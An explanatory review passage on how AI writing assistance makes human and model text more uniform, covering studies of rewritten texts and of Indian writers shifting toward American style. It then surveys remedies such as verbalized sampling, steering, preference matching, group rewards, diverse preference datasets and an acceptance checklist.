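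Most of these studies measure meaning, but wording can change in the opposite direction. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after language models became widely available. The later statements used more varied words to express more similar ideas. A comparison over time can't show that AI caused the change, because applicants may have changed what they wrote about for other reasons.

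### Public writing since ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues published their study of linguistic diversity in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets and combines observations of public writing with experiments in which models rewrote people's texts.

In the observational part of the study, the researchers scored the complexity of 318,490 stories on Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They then calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch. The variance among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. The variance among Reddit stories had no clear trend before the release and fell after it. Among news articles, it dropped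 at the release and then declined gradually.

The researchers also tested whether past AI use improved predictions of the variance based on its own past values. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles, and they suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news. But the news test had little chance of finding an effect, because it used the previous 20 months of AI use and the data ended only 12 months after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit result is also fragile, because that test estimated about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

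Even a reliable prediction would not establish the cause. Abstracts about language and vision research may have become more uniform because so many of the papers were now about large language models. Binoculars, the software that estimated AI use, flags unusually predictable text. If people had adopted a plainer style without using AI, the measured share of AI text could have risen while the variance fell.

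### Texts that models rewrote

The rewriting experiments are much better evidence of causation, because the researchers compared two versions of the same texts. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their syntax and grammar. As mentioned earlier, the variance of complexity fell by 21 to 50%, so the standard deviation fell by 11 to 29%.

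The reduction was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source in the main results. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose by 23%, so rewriting doesn't always make texts more uniform. The models mostly kept the content. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewritten text had an embedding similarity above 0.95, though a pair could score that high despite a small change that mattered to the writer.

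In these experiments, the researchers kept each model's rewrite whole, whereas a writer might restore a favourite phrase or reject the new version. The percentages therefore describe people who paste in a rewrite unedited better than people who choose which changes to keep. Without data on how people used these tools, the experiments can't show how much of the decline in public writing was due to AI.

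The researchers also tested whether rewriting a text hides its author's traits, such as age, gender and political affiliation. They trained classifiers to infer these traits from people's original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, fell by about six points on average. This average understates the loss because some classifiers were only slightly better than guessing even on the original texts.

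| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Rewriting skewed the classifiers' errors toward mistaking Republicans for Democrats, women for men and younger writers for older ones. Some of this loss may have occurred because the classifiers had never seen rewritten text, and training new ones on it might recover part of the information.

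The evidence about individual clues to a writer's traits is weaker. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that rewriting weakened. But the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a very small change that crossed the threshold of statistical significance.

Sourati and colleagues point out that hiding a writer's traits could reduce surveillance and discrimination, but could also make signs of depression harder to detect. In both cases, it is a loss for people who want to sound like themselves.

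### Indian writers and American style

A loss of variety does not show whose style people are moving toward. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined this question in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

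Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions shown, but the accepted text made up an average of 53% of Indians' finished essays and 42% of Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 when both groups used it. This could have happened because Indians wrote more like Americans, Americans wrote more like Indians, or both wrote more like the model.

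The researchers therefore compared people from one country who used AI with people from the other who did not. Indians who used AI wrote more like unassisted Americans, by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans who used AI wrote more like unassisted Indians by only 0.12.

Similarity between groups can rise even if neither group's average moves toward the other's, because it also rises when one group's essays bunch more tightly around their own average. A tester can allow for this by calculating

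adjusted similarity = S_between / √(S_A × S_B)

where S_between is the average similarity between essays from different groups, and S_A and S_B are the averages within each group. If all embeddings have length 1, this is the cosine between the two groups' average essays. Bunching probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.12, since AI increased similarity within both groups by about the same amount.

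The Indian participants used AI more heavily, which explains part of the gap. Dividing each effect by the share of text that came from the model reduces the ratio between them from 1.8 to about 1.5. The researchers also report no significance test for the difference between the two effects. A shift toward American style is likely, but its size is uncertain from this comparison alone.

The two countries' vocabulary also converged, even though individual Indian essays became more varied. Without AI, Indians used a smaller proportion of different words than Americans did. With AI, their proportion rose to the American level, while the Americans' hardly changed. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

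The Indian participants mostly kept their own preferences. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only 14% of them wrote about Christmas with AI, compared with 13% without it. Its first suggestion for a public figure never matched the person an Indian participant finally chose. A smaller share chose an Indian figure with AI (44%) than without it (54%), but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

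The descriptions changed more. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with AI also mentioned lamps, along with family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth", which would suit many festivals. People writing with AI can therefore still name an uncommon preference but leave out the details that explain it.

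In a stronger test, researchers would ask participants what they plan to write before assigning them to write with or without AI. Afterwards, participants could say whether the finished text expresses what they meant. Agarwal and colleagues could only compare groups, since they did not know what the AI users would have written alone.

### Individual gains and collective losses

The best argument for accepting some sameness is that AI gives the most help to the writers who need it most. Doshi and Hauser first measured writers' creativity by asking them for ten words as unlike one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI-generated ideas raised the novelty of stories by 10.7% and ratings of how well written they were by up to 26.6%, bringing their stories level with those of high scorers. AI made little difference to the high scorers' stories. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial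 Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that people working with AI did better on creative tasks than people working alone.

AI also helps second-language writers work faster. With it, the Indian participants finished 35% sooner and the Americans 30% sooner, although each accepted suggestion helped the Indians less. Someone asking for leave may be glad to sound like every other employee, but sounding like everyone else is a bigger loss when the writer wants to explain what a festival means to them.

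Doshi and Hauser compare writing with AI to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using it but readers get a narrower range of stories. How much readers lose depends on how many stories they choose from. Holzner and colleagues found that AI raised people's creative performance by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Suppose that AI raises a reader's enjoyment of the average story by the same amount but reduces the spread of enjoyment by 10%. If enjoyment follows a bell curve, a reader who picks the best of ten stories gains 0.12 standard deviations, while one who picks the best of 1,000 loses 0.05.

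Readers with common tastes may not suffer even that small loss. In the story experiment, AI raised the ratings of weaker writers without lowering those of stronger ones, so the best stories may be as good as before. Readers who want a kind of story that few people write have more to lose, and average ratings don't measure their loss. For a routine email, the benefit to the writer probably outweighs the loss of variety. Whether it does for fiction or a description of one's own culture is unclear, because existing studies don't measure whether readers with unusual tastes still find what they like.

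### What could make the effect fade or grow

Varied AI suggestions can keep people's writing from becoming more alike. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model generated 300 plots under ten different personas. Writers with access to these plots produced stories about as varied as those of unassisted writers. Most people, however, use whatever suggestions their software provides by default.

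Handing more of the writing to AI could have the opposite effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that in most experiments the person stays in charge and uses AI for suggestions, but people can increasingly delegate large parts of the writing. Those who do would have fewer chances to reject a stock phrase or insist on an unusual plot.

AI-written text can also enter the training data of later models. Agarwal et al. and Sourati et al. both warn that this could narrow writing further with each generation of models, but neither group measured it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites work by Shumailov et al. in which models collapsed when each was trained on the output of earlier ones.

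How far the narrowing goes depends on how much new human writing each generation of training data contains. Let V_h be the variance of human writing and V the variance of the current training data. Suppose that a model's text keeps a fraction k of the variance of its training data, and that AI writes a share s of the next generation's data. If human and AI text have the same average, the new variance is

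V_next = (1 − s) V_h + s k V

After many generations, this settles at

V = V_h (1 − s) / (1 − s k)

Setting k = 0.79 matches the smallest reduction that Sourati and colleagues report. If AI writes half of each generation's data, the variance falls to 90% of the human level after one round and eventually settles at 83%. If AI writes 90% of the data, the variance falls to 81% after one round and eventually settles at 35%. It approaches zero only if the data contain no new human writing.

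The calculation assumes that human writing stays as varied as it was. If people imitate the AI text they read, or keep a model's habits after they stop using it, V_h will fall too. Developers could try to filter out AI text, but much of it is partly written by people, and Sourati and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested the detector Binoculars on such mixtures. A filter that removes predictable text would also discard some people's ordinary prose.

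## Correcting the loss by prompting, sampling and training

A person using a commercial chatbot can change only the prompt. Someone who runs an open model can also change how it samples, and developers can change the training and the data. A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of the loss. Prompts can bring out a view that the model has learned but rarely produces. If the view is missing from the training data, developers need to add data that contains it.

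### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the sameness in models' answers to typicality bias and propose a prompt they call verbalized sampling. They instruct the model to write five possible responses to each query, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, they ask for responses with probabilities below 0.10, and lowering this limit makes the answers more varied.

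The prompt should work because a tuned model tends to give the most typical reply to each kind of request. A request for a joke about coffee gets a stock joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a varied set, whose distribution may resemble that of the pretraining data. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text. Direct requests kept returning states such as California and Texas.

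In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompts did, with variety measured as one minus the average embedding similarity. The base model of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 45.4% for variety in poems. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with direct prompts (23.8% of the base model's variety) and about 30% with verbalized sampling (66.8%). Base models often produce off-topic text, so verbalized sampling may have recovered more than 66.8% of the variety that readers would want.

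Part of the gain comes simply from asking for several answers. Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct prompt | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list provides over 90% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories. The probabilities therefore seem to matter most for longer writing.

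Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested verbalized sampling on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that it made stories 1.4 to 1.9 times as varied. Quality scores also rose by 1 to 7 points out of 100, although Zhang and colleagues had found some loss of quality in smaller models.

On 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, verbalized sampling covered more of the valid answers, and nearly all the answers the models gave were correct, so the extra variety did not come from mistakes. The researchers also report no loss of safety or of accuracy in commonsense reasoning.

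Even if the five responses were independent draws from the population, a view that 15% of people hold would be missing from 44% of the sets. That view may also be much less common in the pretraining data than in the population.

### Rewording, temperature and steering

Users can also ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings, across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With it, one model's answers spread over more dimensions, as measured with embeddings (28.9, up from 17.4). However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

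The most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the labelling model could not classify 20% of the plain answers and 39 to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, so the count may have missed some new ideas. The researchers did not establish whether the startling metaphors were any good. A company could put such wording in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, so that users don't have to add it themselves.

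Raising the temperature is a weaker remedy. If each suggestion for a free evening were a single token, a temperature of 2 would turn the 90/9/1 split into about 70/22/7. But if tuning at β = 0.1 has turned a 70/30 preference into 99.98/0.02, a temperature of 2 only brings it back to 98.6/1.4. Restoring 70/30 would take a temperature of 10, which would make longer text incoherent because it flattens the probabilities for every token.

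Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's wording more random, but it does not necessarily widen the range of values the model expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) sampled 21 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the values expressed in their answers.

Min-p sampling discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The Hivemind researchers took min-p's failure to restore variety as evidence that the fix must come from training. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p may never have increased variety. In the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected, it had no advantage over ordinary samplers in quality, variety or the balance between them.

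People who run an open-weight model can instead steer several answers away from one another as the model writes them. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*. Their software generates the answers in parallel and, at each token, adds a vector to each answer's internal activations. It chooses vectors that are at right angles to one another and make the activations span a larger volume. The researchers report more variety than ordinary sampling gives, without a loss of quality, in writing software test cases and in scientific discovery tasks. But the method does not direct the answers toward views that people hold.

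### Seeking rare images

Image researchers use the term "minority sampling" for methods for sampling rare pictures, whatever the pictures show. Earlier methods counted a picture as rare if the generator gave it a low probability. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that such a picture, for example a dog on a white background, may be rare only in that generator's training data.

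They measure rarity with a separate image encoder instead, a network that turns pictures into embeddings. Their main one, DINOv2, learned from 142 million varied images, which stand in for the world. The score of a picture x is

S(x) = Σ log σ_i(x)

where each σ_i(x) measures how strongly a small change to the picture, in one particular direction, changes the encoder's output. The score tends to be higher for common kinds of picture. At intervals during denoising, the method therefore adjusts the unfinished picture in whatever direction lowers S. By this measure, the 25 rarest pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, were mostly birds (60%) and planes (24%), including many ostriches and stealth aircraft.

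The two definitions of rarity can give opposite results. The table shows average scores for generated pictures, where lower means rarer in the world:

| Sampling method | Celebrity faces | ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −222 | −102 |
| Four earlier methods for rare pictures | −139 to −203 | −72 to −126 |
| Guidance by the encoder | −301 | −242 |

All four earlier methods generated faces that were less rare in the world than those from ordinary sampling. The new method's score is weak evidence of its success, because the method works by lowering that score. A more independent test added generated faces to the training data for a classifier of 40 facial attributes. Adding 30,000 faces from the new method raised the F1 score from 0.746 to 0.775, while adding 50,000 from either of two earlier methods raised it to about 0.756.

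The encoder's standard for what is typical still comes from a collection of images. Park and Um list African-American baseball players and long-haired men among their method's atypical results, though neither is unusual in life. The method also needs extra computation at every adjustment. It works best when adjustments begin after the first fifth of the denoising, because the encoder handles the earliest, blurry pictures badly.

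Rare-image sampling counteracts a generator's tendency to produce common pictures, but it doesn't fix a reward model that penalises gloom. A rare image, such as a stealth aircraft in bright sunshine, wouldn't help someone who asked for a gloomy one.

### Changing the tuning objective

Preference collapse occurs partly because the KL penalty ties the tuned model to a lopsided starting model. Xiao and colleagues remove that tie with a method called preference matching, which maximises

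Σ π(y) [r(y) − log π(y)]

The second term adds up to the entropy of the model's answers, so training balances reward against variety. Setting the derivative to zero, as for the standard objective, gives

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

The starting model no longer appears in the result, and there is no β to choose. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, the Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 0.847, so the odds of the first answer are exp(0.847) = 2.33 to 1, which matches the original 70/30 split. With the second answer's reward set to zero, the objective equals 1.204 at 70/30, compared with 1.117 for an even split and 0.847 for always giving the majority's answer.

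The plain version fails on real text, where it gave the small model OPT-1.3B a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard objective. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and values this high usually mean nonsense. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the enormous number of meaningless strings. OPT has 50,272 possible tokens, so there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If a sensible answer's reward is 10 points higher than a meaningless string's, the answer is only about 22,000 times as likely as that string, so the meaningless strings are still far more likely in total.

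A conditional version encourages variety only among meaningful answers and heavily penalises the rest. It reduced the KL divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT (41%). These are clear improvements, but both models' answers were still far from matching the reward model's preferences.

A model that matched the reward model exactly could still fail to match people's preferences. In the earlier example, 60% of people favoured A, 40% favoured B and nobody put the compromise, C, first, but preference matching would turn the fitted rewards into 43% A, 33% C and 25% B. Typicality bias would also remain, because it is part of the reward. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for questions of opinion or taste, since proportional answers to a factual question would include wrong ones.

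### Rewards for groups and individuals

Changing the objective does nothing for people whose tastes the reward model has averaged away. Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for this problem, uses a separate reward model r_g for each group g and maximises the reward of whichever group does worst:

maximise over π: min over g of Σ π(y) r_g(y)

In the same example, max-min training would always choose C, which both groups scored at 7. If both had scored C at only 4, the best policy would be to choose A and B equally often, since each scores 10 with one group and 0 with the other. Each group would then average 5, even though one group is larger. The method therefore protects small groups, but its outputs do not reflect their shares of the population.

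It also needs scores that mean the same thing for every group. If one group rated everything harshly, training would concentrate on pleasing that group, even if it made up only 1% of the population.

Developers who don't know which group each rater belongs to can use a reward model like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which predict a range of scores for each answer, and compare answers by the low end of that range. The tenth percentile of the scores is 0 for A and 7 for C, so this rule also favours the compromise. A's low score shows that some people strongly dislike it, but not who they are.

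A personalized reward model instead predicts one user's ratings from that user's profile or earlier choices. It can serve an atypical preference without imposing it on anyone else, but it takes time to detect one. Suppose that 15% of people have an unusual taste, and that everyone chooses the answer that suits their own taste 70% of the time. A system given these figures treats someone as part of the majority until they have made at least three more choices in the unusual direction than in the usual one, which makes them more likely than not to belong to the 15%. The chance that a person with the unusual taste meets this threshold is 65% after ten comparisons and 96% after 30.

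### Keeping variety through fine-tuning

If variety disappears during supervised fine-tuning, a better reward model comes too late to prevent the loss. Springer and colleagues therefore separate what a model writes about from how well it writes. During pretraining, their models learn from documents labelled with short tags for topics, places, people and so on. During fine-tuning, the models learn to write good answers that fit given tags, but they aren't trained to predict the tags themselves. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then writes a story to match.

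On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter base model had an average entropy of 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the tagged version kept 8.30, preventing about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. Fine-tuning with tags after ordinary pretraining recovered little of the variety, so a developer can't add the method to a finished model. The experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so later preference tuning might still narrow the answers.

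Fine-tuning on answers from the intended population is simpler. Skobelev and colleagues used this method to bring the variety of four models' survey answers close to the human level. They also fine-tuned the models on people's solutions to programming problems. Before this, two models wrote programs that were more varied than people's and two wrote programs that were less varied, and all four moved closer to the human level.

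Their measure compares how often two answers match, which does not show whether the model gives each answer in the right proportion. If a population splits 55/30/15 over how to divide an inheritance and a model splits 15/30/55 over the same options, two answers drawn at random from either one have a 41.5% chance of matching.

Xu and colleagues train a model to choose among several good answers. For each prompt, they collect candidates from several other models and select a set that covers as many different kinds of answer as possible. They then add random noise to the internal representation of a few special tokens, both in training and in use. Since each prompt has several correct answers, the model can learn to treat different noise as a signal for different answers. The results for stories by Qwen2.5-7B show what each part contributes:

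| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Varied answers without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Varied answers with noise | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The varied answers account for most of the gain in variety, while the noise mainly improves quality. The full method gives about as much variety as verbalized sampling and produces better stories, but it requires training the model first. The answers come from other language models, so any view that all of those models omit will still be missing.

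### Collecting preferences that differ

Personalized and group rewards need data that link each rating to the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. (The dataset is unrelated to Xu and colleagues' method of the same name.) Each person described their background and values, then held up to six conversations, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

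The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and about 46 ratings per person, each linked to an anonymous profile. Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should share their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Paying participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes would have cost about £16,000, a small sum for an AI company.

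The sample includes groups chosen to match the British and American censuses, but overall it leans toward White, Western and educated people, and everyone used English. Raters can also choose only among the answers they see, and recruiting more widely would not change that. Zhang, Milli and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes about struggling with a loss. If every candidate answer is secular, the ratings can't show that some people would rather have one that draws on their faith.

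One study surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how common the problem is. Participants chose among answers that leaned toward traditional or secular values, or toward security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely in every country. But when 21 models answered the same 60 everyday prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression. The range of those answers included only 41% of people's preference scores.

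The researchers then asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that emphasised security rose from 30 to 53%. Ordinary sampling would need about 23 answers per prompt, instead of four, to reach 60% if every answer had the same chance of being traditional. With each of four standard ways of adapting a model, including DPO, the model learned the neglected values better from these sets than from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models.

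They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers, which they cannot do with PRISM. People also explained their choices in 44% of cases. But a model wrote the traditional answers, so they may be an outsider's imitation of what religious people would say. Before anyone ranks the candidate answers, developers should ask people who hold each view whether the answers express it properly.

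### More variety without the missing view

A remedy can improve a diversity score without helping a minority. Suppose a model answering questions about inheritance recommends equal shares in 90% of its answers and favours the poorest child in the other 10%, but never mentions the child who cared for the parent. One developer encourages novelty, and the model starts suggesting six new ideas, such as drawing lots or holding an auction, in 5% of answers each, but still never mentions the carer. Another developer instead adds the carer's claim to the training data.

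| | Equal shares | Poorest child | Carer | Six new ideas | Effective number | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 2.7 | 0 |
| Original model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Encouraged to be novel | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 4.8 | 0.30 |
| Carer's claim added | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2.2 | 0.15 |

The novel model has by far the highest effective number, and its total variation distance from the population has also improved slightly. But the 15% who favour the carer are no better represented, and this failure shows only in the count for that particular view.

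### An acceptance check

Testers should choose the prompts and pass marks before they try a remedy, then run the original and corrected models under the same conditions. The pass marks below are examples for a model that should match a population's views:

| Property | Measurement | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Labelled ideas in 300 answers per prompt | Effective number within 20% of people's |
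| Match to the standard | Total variation distance, and each view's share | Distance below 0.15, and every view at half its true share or more |
| Faithfulness to the minority | Blind ratings by people who hold the view | As good as other supporters' own answers |
| Accuracy | Every answer to factual questions, not only the best | No more than one point lost |
| Safety | Repeated dangerous requests | No rise in harmful answers per request |

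For Overton pluralism, testers would measure each answer's coverage and validity instead of the distance. For steerable pluralism, they would measure how faithfully it reflects a requested view. With 300 answers, a view that has a 15% share should appear about 45 times, with a standard error of two percentage points. Because some remedies return several answers, the safety test has to count harm per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of five has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. A remedy should pass every test separately, since a high score for variety can't make up for a missing view or a dangerous answer.

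The remedies differ greatly in cost:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | A narrow default answer | About five times as much text |
| Rare-image guidance | A generator's preference for common pictures | Extra computation for each picture |
| Preference matching | A lopsided starting model or a small β | A new tuning run, and a test for meaningful text |
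| Max-min training | Pooled ratings | A reward model for each group, and lower scores for the majority |
| Personalized rewards | Pooled ratings | Dozens of choices from each user, and some loss of privacy |
| Fine-tuning on people's answers | Narrow tuning data | Thousands of answers from the right population |
| Tags in pretraining | Narrow tuning data | Labelling the data and repeating pretraining |
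| Varied answers with noise | Narrow tuning data | Several other models' answers, and a new fine-tuning run |
| Varied candidates for raters | Preferences that raters could not express | New ratings from several countries |

Verbalized sampling is worth trying first because it takes little effort and helps to locate the fault. If the carer's claim appears when the model lists several recommendations with probabilities, the model has already learned it, and a standing instruction may be enough. If the claim is missing, testers can ask the model to argue for it, as described earlier, before anyone pays for new training or data.
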